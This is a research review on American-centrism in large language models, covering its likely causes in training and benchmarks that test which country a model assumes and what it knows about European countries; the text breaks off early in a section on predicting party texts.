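# American-centrism in large language models: testing for it and simulating users in European countries

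## What American-centrism means and where it may come from

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, human raters or another model compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Almost everyone who uses a language model uses an instruction-tuned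 one.

Such a model will also answer as a described person, say a 58-year-old nurse in Odense who votes in every election. The instruction to do so is called a persona prompt. When researchers put survey questions to that persona, they are using it as a synthetic respondent, a stand-in for someone a pollster would otherwise have to find and interview.

American-centrism is the tendency of a model to use American facts, views or circumstances where the question calls for those of another country. Researchers have mostly studied parts of it under separate names. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses "global bias" for cases where a model gives the American answer to a factual question asked in, for example, Indonesian. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) reserves "US-centric bias" for a model whose values match American opinion better than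 local opinion. A model can have either bias without the other, so it helps to distinguish the kinds of American-centrism.

### One voter, three faults

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to answer in Danish as Mette, a 46-year-old warehouse worker from Aarhus, and to explain how she will vote. Mette picks Venstre because she wants a party of the left. She bases her vote on abortion and gun control, and defends her position on both as a Democrat would against a Republican. She also fears losing her job because she would lose her health insurance with it.

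The mistake about Venstre is a gap in country knowledge, meaning what a model can correctly state about a country's institutions, parties, laws and daily life. Venstre is a centre-right liberal party, although its name means "left". The insurance worry is a mistake about national circumstances, the conditions that people in a country take for granted. Denmark funds health care through taxes and covers residents whether or not they have a job, so a real Mette might dread unemployment, but probably not because of health insurance.

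The fault of viewpoint is harder to identify. Nothing Mette says about abortion is false, and plenty of Danes would agree with her, but she seems to give the issue too much weight. Some Danes do oppose abortion, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, but the subject is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. Because some Dane somewhere holds almost any view, a single reply can't show whether a model has this fault. Testing for it requires many replies, and the usual measure is cultural alignment, which is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches the distribution of opinion in a given population.

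### Facts a model lacks and facts it leaves unused

A model that misplaces Venstre may never have learned the party's position properly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how this happens. Each fact changes the model's weights during pretraining, and the expected size of the change is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the text. Rare facts cause small, irregular changes, which later training on more common material tends to overwrite. The model can also do well on average by predicting a generic continuation instead of the rare correct one. The survey covers rare knowledge in general, which would include the programme of a small Danish party.

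The other possibility is that the model has learned the fact but does not use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The problem here is the model's default answer when the prompt does not specify a country. Naming the country in the prompt can correct this, but it does not help when the model lacks the fact.

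A weak grasp of the language can be mistaken for either. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested roughly 80 models in 13 locales (a country or region paired with a language spoken there), including French, Dutch, Polish and Greek ones. They measured how much worse each model did in the local language on questions that need no local knowledge, then removed the effect of that handicap from its results on questions that do. The adjusted results favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and locale. So a model may score poorly in Polish more because its Polish is weak than because it has learned little about Poland.

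### American, Western or left-wing

If a tester finds that a model's opinions differ from those of Jordanians, the difference may reflect a general Western bias rather than American-centrism. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines Western bias as a systematic tendency to fall back on Western values, norms, entities and practices, even where the prompt specifies a non-Western setting. A model with a strong Western bias could suit a Dane quite well, since Denmark is a Western country.

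Researchers can show a Western tilt by comparing the model's answers with those of several Western and several non-Western populations. To show American-centrism in Denmark, they need to compare the model's distance from Americans with its distance from Danes, which only works on questions where Americans and Danes disagree. This limits the comparison considerably, because the national value profiles of the countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied mostly correlated with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95.

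A result from Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, shows why the choice of comparison country matters so much. They took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered and measured how closely models matched each country before and after instruction tuning. Meta's Llama 2 began 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion and ended 3.5 points closer to American. Against Jordan, the American lead grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. Against Germany and Australia it did not change significantly. Someone with only the Nigerian and Jordanian figures would have reported a drift towards America, when the German figure fits a drift towards the West in general. (These are changes. A model could still have sat closer to Americans than to Germans all along.)

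Some popular instruments are too coarse to tell an American lean from a Danish one. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, a two-axis chart of national values drawn from survey answers. All ten models that gave enough answers to be placed, including French and Chinese ones, landed in the half associated with self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad interpreted this as a Western tilt. But changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Results this unstable may still be good enough to tell broad regions apart.

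Measuring a model's left-right tilt requires comparing its answers with those of each party's voters in a single country. Support for tax-funded health care for everybody marks a person as left of centre in the United States, but it barely predicts how a Dane votes. A model scored on an American scale may therefore be rated left-wing for an answer that a Danish conservative would also give.

### The weight of American text

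The most common explanation for American-centrism begins with the amount of English in pretraining data. English made up about 93% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and about 90% of Llama 2's, according to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026). The share is lower in Common Crawl, the huge public archive of raw web pages that most developers draw from. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's pages there.

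English training text could lead a model to give an American answer to a Danish question because people writing for their compatriots don't name their country. They write "the president", "open enrolment" or "call 911" and trust the reader to know which country they mean. A model trained on millions of such sentences learns the most common continuation, which is American if Americans wrote most of them.

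The argument that training data causes American-centrism requires the data to be American, not just English. Nayeem and Rafiei provide some evidence that it is. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining collections. American forms made up 73 to 87% of the spelling matches and 61 to 75% of the vocabulary matches. In 21 public datasets for instruction tuning and related training, 76% of nearly 29 million matches were American. These counts are good evidence about exposure to American English but only indirect evidence about facts or values, since a Dane writing for an international audience may well spell "color" without a u.

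In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran a controlled experiment on pretraining. They suspected that models mix up countries partly because developers reduce web pages to plain text and discard the address that shows where a page came from. They trained small models from scratch on English-language news, some with each article's web address, country and continent at the top and some without, and kept everything else the same. Then they asked identical questions about two countries with different right answers and checked whether the model's preference shifted the right way for both. All models were given the country's name during this test. Among models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), those trained with labels shifted correctly in 24.1% of cases and those trained without them in 21.4%. With 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and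 6.0%.

Loss of provenance has been tested as a cause, and its effect is modest. The same experiments also provide evidence about the quantity of text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a whole continent out of training, the models predicted text from that continent worse, and labels did not make up for it. Nobody in this line of work has yet run the more telling experiment of varying the American share of a large model's training text and measuring how its answers in Danish change.

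The quantity of training text is unlikely to be the only cause. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, studied why models working in Arabic favour Western names and things. They found that models struggled with some Arab names that occur very often in the training text, because the same written words also had other meanings. They also found that the way models split words into fragments made this worse. Danish has its own ambiguities, but the Arabic result would need to be checked before applying it to Danish.

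### What travels between languages

The share of water in the human body is the same whatever language the question is asked in, so a model that states it correctly in English but not in Greek has a defect. Developers try to fix such defects with cross-lingual alignment, a family of methods that bring a model's internal representations of different languages closer together. Other answers, such as the emergency number, depend on where the user lives. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) asked whether alignment also makes models answer "911" to users everywhere.

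They started from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and worked in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They compared four methods:

- fine-tuning on 6,000 English instructions and answers, machine-translated into the six languages;
- the same kind of fine-tuning, plus a training signal that makes the model represent a sentence and its translation alike in its middle layers;
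- training that favours answers in the language of the question over English ones, and the reverse for English questions;
- no training at all, only a nudge to the model's internal activity, while it answers, in the direction typical of English questions.

Han and colleagues measured the outcome with two tests. Global MMLU has academic and professional questions whose answers are the same everywhere. BLEnD has questions about everyday life in particular countries, and they removed the country's name so that the language was the only clue to which country was meant. They plotted the change on one test against the change on the other and called the plot the transfer-localization plane.

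On average, every method improved the universal answers, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and made the local answers worse. The method that favours answers in the language of the question gained 1.9 points on the universal questions and lost 3.4 on the local ones. Plain fine-tuning worsened the local answers least. About 40% of the local questions included an answer associated with the United States or Britain, and under all three methods that involve training, the model chose that answer increasingly often as training went on.

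Pulling the languages together seems to be enough to lower local accuracy. Local accuracy fell even with the fourth method, which added no text and so could not have brought in English-speaking assumptions through translated conversations.

Han and colleagues call the loss "cultural erasure", which slightly overstates their evidence. When they nudged the model with plain fine-tuning in the direction typical of questions that name a country, its local score rose from 46.9 to 48.1%, so the model still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. The more strongly aligned models responded less, and none of the trained models lost all of its added preference for American and British answers. Han and colleagues conclude that some of the knowledge is permanently lost. They may be right, but one technique's failure to recover it doesn't prove that.

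This makes transfer the best-tested of the proposed causes, though the test covered one model and only two European languages, and did not separate American from British answers. Transfer also seems to add to an existing lean towards those answers. Even the base model, when nudged towards local answers, chose the American or British option in 30% of the cases that offered one.

### Example answers and raters

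The last possible source is instruction tuning, whose data often has a higher share of English than the web does. Ryan and colleagues found that UltraChat, a widely used collection of example conversations, was 99.9% English and that another collection, the Tülu mixture, was 87% English. The raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. A rater in Ohio might prefer an answer about sick leave that fits the United States, and after enough such choices the model could learn to assume American conditions by default.

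Some part of instruction tuning seems to contribute to American-centrism. The shift in opinion against Jordan and Nigeria appeared during this stage, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave American answers more often than their base versions. There is much less evidence that American raters are responsible. Ryan and colleagues found a similar trend in all four chat models they followed, although three had learned from GPT-4's preferences, with no human raters at that step. American raters could have influenced those three only indirectly, through GPT-4's own training.

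Ryan and colleagues also examined the scoring model used to train one of the chat models, Starling. The scoring model's ranking of countries closely matched American opinion in Gallup polls, but Starling did not adopt that ranking and stayed close to its base model. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found, in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, that supervised fine-tuning generally set a model's values and preference tuning rarely changed them afterwards. If American assumptions enter during instruction tuning, they seem more likely to come from the example answers than from the raters.

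The developer's nationality doesn't explain much either. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese models also resemble American survey respondents more than Chinese respondents. Using a Chinese model, giving the model a Chinese persona and asking questions in Chinese each reduced the American lean only slightly.

Rystrøm and colleagues hoped to use Danish and Dutch to tell whether a model's values come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, because each language is spoken mainly in one country. They expected questions in Danish to bring out Danish values if pretraining was the source, and American values if it was instruction tuning in English. The results differed between languages and between models. The reasoning also has a flaw, because American values could reach Danish answers during pretraining, through the same transfer that Han and colleagues studied.

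American raters are only a plausible cause of American-centrism until someone tests their effect directly. A direct test would tune one base model twice on the same prompts, once with Danish raters and once with American raters, and compare the answers. Ryan and colleagues used finished models that others had released, which they acknowledge kept them from testing single changes to the procedure.

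## Testing which country a model assumes

To find out which country a model assumes, a tester asks a question whose answer depends on the country, without naming one. "What is the emergency phone number?" works well because the right answer is 911 for an American and 112 for a Dane. When the question is asked in Danish, the language is the only clue to the country, so a model that answers 911 has assumed the United States. Adding "in Denmark" would instead test whether the model knows the Danish number.

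The most thorough test of this kind is LocQA, which Mor-Lan and colleagues built from 44 questions on topics such as public holidays, driving licences, the shape of a stop sign and the usual greeting on the phone. Sixteen annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. This produced 2,156 reference answers across 49 locales. A second annotator checked every translation and answer.

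LocQA's translators had to word each question so that it didn't indicate a country. In Hebrew, they used the general word for a parliament because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel. A Danish translation would have to avoid "Folketinget" for the same reason. LocQA has no Danish version; its only European languages are English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models the questions, without instructions or answer options. The newest were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer their developers' latest. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the responses by listing the reference answers each one presented as correct, leaving out any mentioned only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US".

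Human checkers agreed with 92% of 80 sampled judgements. When GPT-5-mini repeated the judging, its US bias scores correlated at 0.99 with the first set, so the choice of judge seems to matter little. But the human-checked sample averaged fewer than seven judgements per language, and adding a language would require checking the judge again in that language.

### The US bias score

Counting American answers is not enough, because some of them are also correct elsewhere. The reference answer for the drinking age in Indonesia is 21, as in the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may simply be right. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap that the reference answers already contain:

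US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share of reference answers that equal the American answer

Suppose a language has two locales and the test has four questions, which makes eight reference answers. One of the eight matches the American answer, so the expected share of American answers is 0.125. The model gives the American answer in three of its four responses, so the observed share is 0.75. Its US bias is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625.

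The published score is the average over the 11 languages other than English. Each language has the same weight, so Spanish, with 20 locales, counts no more than Italian, with one. (One of the 20 Spanish locales is the United States itself, where an American answer in Spanish is the right one.)

The average score across all models was 0.24. Half of the responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from the overlap. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42, and Falcon 3 scored close to zero.

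A model can score low on US bias without giving local answers. In 18.2% of the responses from instruction-tuned models, the judge found neither a local answer nor the American one, because the model had refused, hedged or gone off topic. The rate ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and models that gave usable answers more often also had higher US bias (a correlation of 0.80). When Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores without these responses, the ranking of models stayed mostly the same (a correlation of 0.81 with the original). A tester comparing two models should still check how often each gave a usable answer.

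### Five kinds of American answer

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the responses into five types. The shares are averages across models.

| Type | What the model does | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the right local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, lists Korea (+82), the US and Canada (+1) and Japan (+81) |
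| Selection | Chooses, from several answers valid for the language, the one that matches the US | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, answers 911, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain |
| Erasure | Gives the American answer in place of the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, answers 17 September 1787 |
| Framing | Uses the US as a point of comparison | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, answers for Spanish and then for English |
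| Valid overlap | Gives an answer that is right in both places | Control category | Asked in Indonesian for the drinking age, answers 21 |

Some of these types do much more harm than others. Erasure leaves the user with a wrong answer in about one response in 15. Intrusion is more than twice as common, but the Korean user in the example still got the right code. Selection may have nothing to do with the United States, since a model that answers 911 in Spanish could be answering for Mexico, which has far more people than Spain. The erasure rate is therefore a better single measure of real failures than the US bias score.

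The scores also vary by subject:

| Subject | Observed share | Expected share | US bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.406 | 0.103 | 0.304 |
| Language | 0.688 | 0.455 | 0.233 |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.666 | 0.472 | 0.195 |
| Leisure and culture | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.071 |
| Law | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.052 |

These results don't show that models are safe on legal questions. The law category has only three questions, on jaywalking, pepper spray and paid holiday, while questions on the drinking age, parental leave and turning right on a red light are under "state and country". More than half of the reference answers on law are the same as the American ones, so the law score could not exceed 0.462 even if a model always gave the American answer. Dividing each score by the maximum possible for its category puts language first, at 43%, followed by holidays (37%) and state and country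 (34%). Law and leisure are near 10%, though leisure also has only three questions.

The wording of some questions makes an American answer more likely, such as one that asks when the declaration of independence was signed. Germany has no such document, so the reference answer can be "not applicable", but a German who asks this very probably means the American declaration. The language questions don't distinguish an American assumption from a British one. A model that describes English verbs to a Spanish speaker has assumed English, and its answer would match a British reference as well as an American one.

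### Instruction tuning and longer lists

A model may also favour one country among several that share a language. To measure this, Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each locale's share of the matches in a model's responses by its share in the reference answers. A result above 1 means that the model over-represents the locale. In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali scored below 1. Population explains part of the pattern, but a locale with ten times as many speakers scored only 0.19 higher. A French default can be as wrong as an American one for a user in Geneva, and the US bias score does not measure this.

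Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction tuning increased US bias but tended to even out the differences between countries that share a language. They compared about a dozen open models with their base versions. To get usable answers from the base models, they began every prompt with three solved questions whose answers are the same in every country, such as 2 + 2 and the largest ocean. US bias rose in every model family, and larger models had higher scores than smaller ones.

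Their explanation is that instruction tuning teaches models to be helpful by covering more possibilities. A base model gives one answer, while an instruction-tuned model lists several countries and nearly always includes the United States. To check this, they counted the valid answers in each response. The increase in that number had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Its correlation with the evening-out was only 0.47 and not statistically significant, so longer lists are a much better explanation for the increase in US bias than for the evening-out.

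The scoring method probably accounts for part of that 0.95. It counts a response as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it, so a model that names five countries has five chances to include the United States.

### Would another country score as high?

Suppose someone asks in Danish for the international phone code, and a model first gives +45 for Denmark, the right code for a Dane, then +46 for Sweden, +49 for Germany and +1 for the United States. The US bias score counts this response as fully American, but the same scoring with Germany as the reference would count it as fully German. A high score therefore shows American-centrism only if other foreign countries score lower.

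The formula works for any country, but Mor-Lan and colleagues report it only for the United States. As a control, a tester could run the judge again on the same responses with German, Japanese and British answers as the reference, which would take few extra resources.

The closest test so far uses a different set of questions. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions about culture, such as which legends explain the land and which film industries exist. They asked eight models these questions in 24 languages and told the models to choose the place themselves. Depending on the model, 43 to 78% of the answers were about a country where the question's language is official. Among foreign countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States, and the eighth had a tie.

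In most of the European languages, Japan also came up more often than the United States. In German, Japan came up 485 times in 10,560 answers and the United States 237 times. In French the counts were 832 and 557, and in Spanish 843 and 588. The United States was ahead in Catalan and Basque. Across all 24 languages, the United States came up more often than Japan on geography and the economy.

This doesn't refute LocQA, because a model free to choose a place for a question about legends may pick Japan as an interesting example without assuming that the user lives there. But it does mean that we can't assume the United States is the foreign country every model picks most often. The United States seems more likely to come first on practical and economic matters than on customs. As with LocQA, the preference appears to come from the later stages of training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues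 saw the first clear signs of it after supervised fine-tuning.

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found something similar inside three small open models. They trained decoders to turn a model's internal activity at each layer into a sentence, then used them to test which culture the model was processing while it answered questions about ten named countries. When the decoded culture was wrong, it was typically Japan for Llama 3.1 8B, whatever country the question was about, and the United States for Gemma 3 4B. Some of these errors may come from the decoders, since they are language models too.

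A cleaner way to handle responses that list several countries is to give them their own label. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese about taxes, labour rights, pensions and similar subjects. The prompts named no country. One annotator read all 2,520 responses and marked whether each relied on the rules of a single country, compared several or stayed general. A second annotator gave the same label in 83% of a sample of 150.

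When given no further instructions, the American models answered 29% of the English prompts with American rules. Another 35% of their answers covered several countries, and 35% were general. Under LocQA's counting method, answers covering several countries would also have counted as American if they included American rules.

Wang and Suresh then told the models to give only one answer instead of a list. The models used American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English prompts. In answers to Chinese prompts, they used Chinese rules 53.3% of the time and American rules only about 2% of the time.

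It is unclear which of the two Danish resembles, because there is much less Danish text about Denmark's institutions than Chinese text about China's. The English result also matters in Europe, because many Europeans write to chatbots in English. A Dutch employee who asks in English for a short answer about unemployment insurance will probably get the American rules.

Different parts of the same answer can follow different countries' conventions. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that models free to choose the unit gave sums of money in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time, but gave distances in Germany only in metric units. The dollar result is weak evidence of an American default, because dollars are also the usual currency for international comparisons. However, a tester who checks only one kind of fact could easily miss or overstate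 such a default.

### When the question names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also ran their questions with the locale stated at the start, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" This removes the ambiguity, so an American answer is an error unless the correct answer is the same in both countries. They measured how often each model was right and what share of its errors involved the American answer.

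In more accurate models, a larger share of the errors favored the United States. The correlation was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70% right. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the preference for the United States is "sticky" and will persist in larger models.

The figures support a weaker claim, that a tester who names the country should still look for American answers among the remaining mistakes, especially in a strong model. The American share of errors can rise even when users get fewer American answers. If one model makes 30 errors in 100 answers, 6 of them American, and a better model makes 10, 4 of them American, the share doubles from 20 to 40%. The judge in this experiment also recorded any mention of the American answer, even for comparison, so a wrong answer that ended with "unlike in the US" would count.

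The same caution applies to persona prompts, most of which name the country, and to models steered towards local answers.

### The same default in advice

An American default is harder to notice in advice than in factual answers, because factual questions have a right answer for each country and requests for advice usually don't. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, looked for this default in recommendations. They used GPT-4o to write questions that nine types of consumer might ask, from the budget-conscious to the technology enthusiast, on ten topics such as hotel chains, laptops and universities. In March 2025 they sent the 2,070 questions, all in English, from Sweden to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each question in a new chat and used GPT-4o to extract the top five recommendations from every response.

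To compare regions, they divided the number of American recommendations by the number of European ones and took the natural logarithm, after adding 0.5 to both counts so that the result was defined even when a count was zero. With 70 American and 20 European recommendations, the result is ln(70.5 / 20.5), or about 1.24. Zero means equal numbers, and a negative result means more European recommendations. They averaged these values over the nine types of consumer.

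GPT-4o and Gemini favoured American over European options on all eight topics where this comparison was possible. GPT-4o's average for hotel chains was 1.17, which means about three American chains for every European one. For universities the ratio was between eight and nine to one. DeepSeek also leaned towards the United States on seven topics, but for weekend trips it recommended European cities almost three times as often as American ones. (Rienecker and colleagues write that the ratios for GPT-4o and Gemini approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison. Their own results for hotels and electric cars are well below that.)

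An equal split between American and European recommendations is not always a fair standard. GPT-4o recommended American laptops over 140 times as often as European ones, but Europe has no large laptop makers. Rienecker and colleagues therefore checked some topics against outside rankings. Of the ten largest running shoe brands in their data, four were American, three European and three Asian. The top ten in one world university ranking included five European and four American institutions. The models' recommendations were mostly American on both topics, so the market explains only part of the imbalance.

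The most useful topics for detecting American-centrism are those where the right advice depends on where the user lives. Verizon was among the top five phone companies in 88% of Gemini's responses and 85.5% of DeepSeek's, but nobody in Sweden can get an ordinary mobile subscription from Verizon. Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions for a weekend trip were all American cities. A user in another country might be happy with an American brand of running shoes, but these phone and travel suggestions make sense only for a user in the United States.

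All the questions were in English, which probably makes the American default look stronger than it would in Swedish. *The Language Blind Spot* (Žatuchin, 2026) compared answers about 66 brands from 11 northern and central European countries in 12 languages, including Danish. Switching from English to a brand's home language raised the share of responses that named the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands and by 15 for international ones. The prompts behind these figures asked for the leading companies in a stated market, and the models could search the web, so the increase comes more from language and sources than from a default country. Žatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company with its own index of brand visibility. Still, the difference is large enough that an audit in English is weak evidence of the advice a Dane gets in Danish.

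Developers have also replaced the three models several times since March 2025. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) covers newer ones. In the autumn of 2026, Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and pick a favourite. The questions were in English and named no country. Parikh did not analyse the results by country, but the most common airline was Delta when the models named a brand and Singapore Airlines when they picked a favourite. The most common watch likewise changed from Rolex to Seiko, and the most common supermarket from Walmart to Aldi.

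For services tied to a place, the answers mostly stayed American. The most common answer for a bank changed from Chase to Ally Bank, which serves only the United States, and for a fast-food chain from McDonald's to Chick-fil-A. The most common mobile carrier changed from Verizon to T-Mobile, though T-Mobile also sells subscriptions in Poland and the Czech Republic. Newer models seem quite willing to recommend foreign products, but they still tend to assume that the user lives in the United States.

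## Testing what a model knows about a country

To test a model's knowledge of Denmark, a tester names Denmark in the question, whereas LocQA's questions don't specify a country. A wrong answer then suggests that the model lacks the fact or can't retrieve it in the language of the question.

Such a test needs many questions with reliable local answers. Exams are a convenient source because local authorities have already written the questions and answers.

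### Local exams

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 multiple-choice questions from school exams, professional licences and driving tests in 52 countries and 44 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at the time, answered about 77% of a sample correctly. Its accuracy also varied by subject within a single language. In Greek, it scored 71.3% overall but only 54.1% on medical licence questions.

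A model can score low on local subjects simply because those subjects are hard, so Romanou and colleagues also compared exams within one subject, history. GPT-4o did better on general history than on regional history in every language that allowed the comparison except Telugu.

The follow-up, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has over 220,000 questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, and every prompt names the country. It sorts the questions into four types according to how the answer depends on place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the original language, averaged over languages. Gemma 4 31B was the best of the models with downloadable weights.

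| Type of question | Example | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 70.9 |
| Answer differs by country | A speed limit | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| Widely documented fact about a place | A major war | 86.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | A folk custom | 75.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
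| All questions | | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 67.3 |

All the models in the study did worse on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones, by about 14 points on average. The three commercial models are no longer their developers' newest, but this pattern will probably last longer than the exact scores.

Questions whose answer differs by country matter most when testing for American-centrism, because a model can get them wrong by giving another country's rule. *Beyond translation*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the project, describes a hypothetical chatbot that answers a question in Greek about local traffic rules in fluent Greek, but according to British law. Multiple-choice exams are poor at catching this error, because if none of the four options is the British or American rule, the model can't choose it and may find the right answer by elimination.

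The scores also can't be compared between countries, as Romanou and colleagues warn, because each country's exams cover different subjects at different levels. GPT-5.5's 90.5% in Dutch doesn't show that its knowledge of the Netherlands is better than its knowledge of a country where it scored 80%. The best model scored only 31.7% in Galician, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, so a score that low makes the questions or the answer key look suspect. The Danish part has 446 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

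### Missing facts and weak language

INCLUDE-2.0 also has an English translation of every question, which helps distinguish missing knowledge from poor language skills. A model that answers a question correctly in English but not in Danish has learned the fact but has trouble with the Danish. If it gets both versions wrong, it probably hasn't learned the fact.

On questions about particular places, the four commercial models in the study scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Of the 20 open-weight models, 18 scored higher in English, by up to 11 points. A test given only in Danish is therefore least reliable for small open-weight models.

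Only part of the commercial models' advantage in the original language comes from local knowledge. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 5.6 points lower in English on questions that have the same answer everywhere. GPT-5.5 translated the questions without a full human check, so some of the English versions may be faulty.

To find facts missing from nearly all models, Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. These questions, which they call "knowledge-dark", accounted for 13.6% of the questions about fixed facts tied to a place, and over 30% for Ghana. The share was 30.9% for Hungary and 16.3% for Finland, but each of these two figures is based on fewer than 100 questions.

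"Dark" may be the wrong word for some of these questions, because the models did significantly worse than guessing on over half of Hungary's. Models that lack a fact should guess and be right about a quarter of the time. To do worse, they must choose the same wrong answer, either because they share a misconception or because the answer key is wrong.

### What German parties stand for

The largest test of political knowledge covers Germany. Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing and identity-document company, built the benchmark for public authorities choosing a model. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes it and reports results for 39 models.

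The political part uses the Wahl-O-Mat, a public website that helps Germans compare their views with those of the parties. Before each major election, the parties state whether they agree with, disagree with or are neutral on 30 to 40 propositions. Dalerci and colleagues collected 4,788 positions from 64 parties across the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. They then asked each model how a given party would respond to a given proposition, which tests the model's knowledge of the parties rather than its own party preferences.

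The best models got about two thirds right:

| Model | Developer's region | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Large | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | United States | Small | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | Large | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | Large | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Europe | Medium | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | United States | Large | 62.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | United States | Medium | 61.9% |
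| Mistral Large 3 | Europe | Large | 61.0% |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral 8x7B | Europe | Medium | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | China | Medium | 60.1% |

European models did no better than the others. They made up 16 of the 39 models but took only three of the top ten places, and the best of them came fifth. Size mattered more than origin, especially among the European models, where median accuracy was 31.2% for small models and about 58.7% for both medium and large ones. Random guessing among three answers would score 33.3%, so a typical small European model showed no usable knowledge of German parties. However, GPT-4o Mini beat the much larger GPT-4o.

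SauerkrautLM is a version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B that a German company trained further on German. Mixtral itself missed the top ten, so the extra training may have helped, but the difference could be as small as 0.6 points.

An accuracy of 67% is hard to interpret, partly because the 64 parties include many that most Germans have never voted for. Every position counts equally, so a model could know the main parties well and still score poorly. Some right answers also reflect an ability to infer positions, which is useful in a model that stands in for voters but different from knowing the facts. DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 all came out before the February 2025 election, so they had to infer the 2025 positions from what they knew about the parties.

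MÖVE also can't show American-centrism, because it has no American counterpart. A tester could add one by asking the same models how Democrats and Republicans would answer similar propositions. The results are of limited use for choosing a model now, because none of the 39 models dates from 2026 and the only OpenAI models it tested that were available solely as a paid service were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The same method would be easy to use in any country where a voting advice website publishes the parties' own answers, as StemWijzer does in the Netherlands.

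### How predictable a party's texts are

Researchers can also test a model's political knowledge without asking it questions. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well models predict the parties' own texts.

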